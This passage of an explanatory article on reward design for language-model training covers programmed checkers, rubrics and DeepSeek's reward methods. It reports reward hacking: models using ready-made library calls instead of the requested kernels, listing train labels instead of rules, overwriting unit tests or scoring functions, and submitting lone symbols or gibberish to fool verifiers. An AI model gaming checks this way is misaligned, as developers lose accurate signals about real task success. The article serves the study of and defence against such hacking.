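Programmed rewards improved maths and programming but had little effect on how an AI judge rated general responses. The final stage, which used a reward model, raised those ratings but had little effect on maths and programming. It also included new general prompts, so the higher ratings can't all be attributed to the reward model. The gain on Arena-Hard may be partly an artefact, because DeepSeek collected the reward model's training labels using that benchmark's prompt format.

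### Passing the check without doing the task

A checkable reward is exact only about what it checks. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a case in which models are asked to write kernels, which are low-level programs for graphics processors, and unit tests check the output. Some models pass by calling ready-made functions from a standard library, which produce the right numbers, instead of writing the requested kernel.

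Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured a similar shortcut in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them as going east or west, and the model has to find a rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train goes east if it has a red car" is a proper rule. A model can instead write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which gives the right label for every train in the puzzle but explains nothing. A checker that tests only those labels accepts both answers.

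To tell general rules from lists of specific trains, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list, a shortcut, fails because train0 no longer exists. GPT-5-mini gave 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. Some looked like rules but listed the names of individual cars.

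Models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o, took no shortcuts. They differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept growing when the checker looked only at labels, but stayed near zero when it used renamed trains. A better checking program fixed the problem without a learned reward model, but this fix applies only to tasks where renaming leaves the right answer unchanged.

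Better tests can make it harder for faulty code to earn a programming reward. DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate varied and very large inputs, then kept the test cases that exposed flaws in known wrong solutions. This doesn't stop a model from tampering with the tests, however. Helff and colleagues cite cases in which models overwrote unit tests or altered the scoring function.

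### Why some checker errors matter more than others

Researchers disagree about how much damage a faulty checker does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets out the two positions. The first is that training tolerates errors, including noise in up to 20% of verdicts, and that any hacking was already present in the starting model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes this view. The second is that training amplifies hacking, even when there is only a trace of it at first.

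Much of the disagreement may come from the type of error. As with learned reward models, one exploitable error does more harm than many scattered ones. If a checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so answering correctly is still the best strategy. If the checker's only error is to accept a lone "{" as the answer to any problem, a policy that can solve 40% of problems earns 0.4 on average by attempting them, but 1 by always writing "{".

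Training may not correct such a habit once the policy has learned it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a correct answer requires every replacement in a sequence to be right, but the checker tests only the last pair, so hacks earn the same reward as correct answers. Under GRPO, a group in which every answer passes provides no training signal, even if half of the answers are wrong.

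*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests checker errors much as a gold-model experiment tests a proxy. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately degraded checkers while an exact program scores every output. In every repeated run, training on one of the degraded checkers led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second checker that was too lenient lowered the true reward even more.

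### Matching answers in mathematics

Programs that compare maths answers can reject correct ones because the same value can be written in many ways. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used answer-matching programs on four maths datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. However, they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset, because they missed equivalences such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

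Rejecting correct answers wastes training data but gives the policy nothing to exploit. To recover some of these answers, Huang and colleagues added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that gave a second opinion on everything the rules rejected. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each checker:

| Checker | Best average on six maths tests | Did the policy exploit it? |
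|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | – |
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same model trained to verify answers | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

Training the language model to verify answers made it more accurate on a fixed test set. Among answers the rules rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But the policy learned to get its answers accepted by submitting a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The table shows each run at its best, so it leaves out this collapse. The same mismatch between held-out accuracy and policy quality occurs with preference-trained reward models.

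In a separate test, the general language model also accepted a meaningless symbol as a correct answer 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the trained version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A stronger policy might therefore exploit the checker in the third row.

A verifier that gave its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning, was much harder to exploit. It accepted meaningless symbols 0.2% of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Raychev and colleagues also got better policies from judges that answered directly. But the direct verifier was twice as large as the exploited one and was trained differently, so leaving out the reasoning may not be the only cause.

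### Rubrics for tasks without one right answer

Many questions have better and worse answers but no single correct one. For these, developers can write a rubric, which *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. An AI judge checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward.

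Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. A rubric might award 3 points for asking the child's age, 2 for listing signs that need urgent care and 1 for warning against aspirin. A response that does only the first two earns 5 of 6 points, or a reward of 0.83. The developer can see why a response scored well, which is difficult with a reward model that outputs only a number. But anything the rubric doesn't list, such as a false claim about dosage, doesn't affect the reward, and the AI judge can misapply the listed criteria.

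*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority vote of a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at a score of 0.316. Rubrics therefore don't prevent over-optimisation, though a better judge can at least delay it.

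Rubrics can also supplement a programmed check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise false steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right. Such a rubric would mark down answer D in the apple problem. The survey also cites a study in which programmed rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

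It is less clear whether rubrics work better than a preference-trained reward model. A controlled comparison would train the same policy on the same prompts with each kind of reward, then ask people to judge the results. None of the studies described here did this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubric-trained policies beat strong baselines on both rubric-scored tests and multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice results are the more independent evidence, since the policies had trained on rubric scores, but they don't show which responses people prefer. Huang and colleagues did change only the reward, but their learned verifiers judged whether answers were correct, not which responses people would prefer.

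Checkable and preference-trained rewards also overlap. The alternating method trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the second model's verdict matches a preference label. This changes how a reward model uses preference comparisons, but the method still requires them.

### How developers combine rewards in 2026

DeepSeek's reports show how one developer's mix has changed:

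| | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are easy to check | Rules and unit tests | Rules and unit tests |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Reward model that outputs a single number, trained on AI-labelled pairs | Rubrics and a generative reward model |
| Combining abilities | One policy trained on a mixture of rewards | Separate specialists that teach a final model |

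*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human annotations. The risk is that a model that overrates a certain kind of answer will both write it and reward it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separate reward models tend to overrate the same responses when they share their pretraining.

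V4 also no longer needs a final stage that mixes rewards from different areas. DeepSeek trains a specialist model for each area with its own rewards. The final model then writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each next token.

Other developers disclose less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play data, for instance, include creativity and consistency over long conversations. The survey notes that developers often document these practices only in part. Public reports therefore show that rubrics are in commercial use, but not how much of training depends on them or whether most developers have followed DeepSeek in giving up the older kind of reward model.

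Some prompts need two kinds of reward. If a user asks for a product description that includes the word "waterproof" three times, a program can count the word but can't tell whether the text describes the product. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) says that earlier projects added a preference-trained reward model or an AI judge to check whether the response does what the user asked. Either one takes extra memory and time during training.

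### Which findings no longer apply

Many experiments on reward models concern errors that arise when a model learns from preference comparisons. A program that checks answers by comparing numbers has no Bradley–Terry scores to calibrate and doesn't learn from noisy preference labels, so collecting more comparisons or averaging several reward models can't improve it. Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas for the rise and fall of the gold score to learned proxies, and there is no reason to expect the same curves from a set of unit tests.

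There is also less reason to use a KL penalty, because a program can compare two numbers however unusual the surrounding text is. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

A program that checks answers can still make more errors when the policy's answers change. For example, the maths checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. If a language model helps decide the reward, whether by matching answers or applying a rubric, the findings about learned judges are relevant too.

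A model can also over-optimise a purely programmed reward, and the developer can't detect this from the training reward alone. The developer needs a second check that isn't used in training, such as hidden unit tests or Helff and colleagues' renamed trains, and should stop training or repair the reward when the two results start to diverge.
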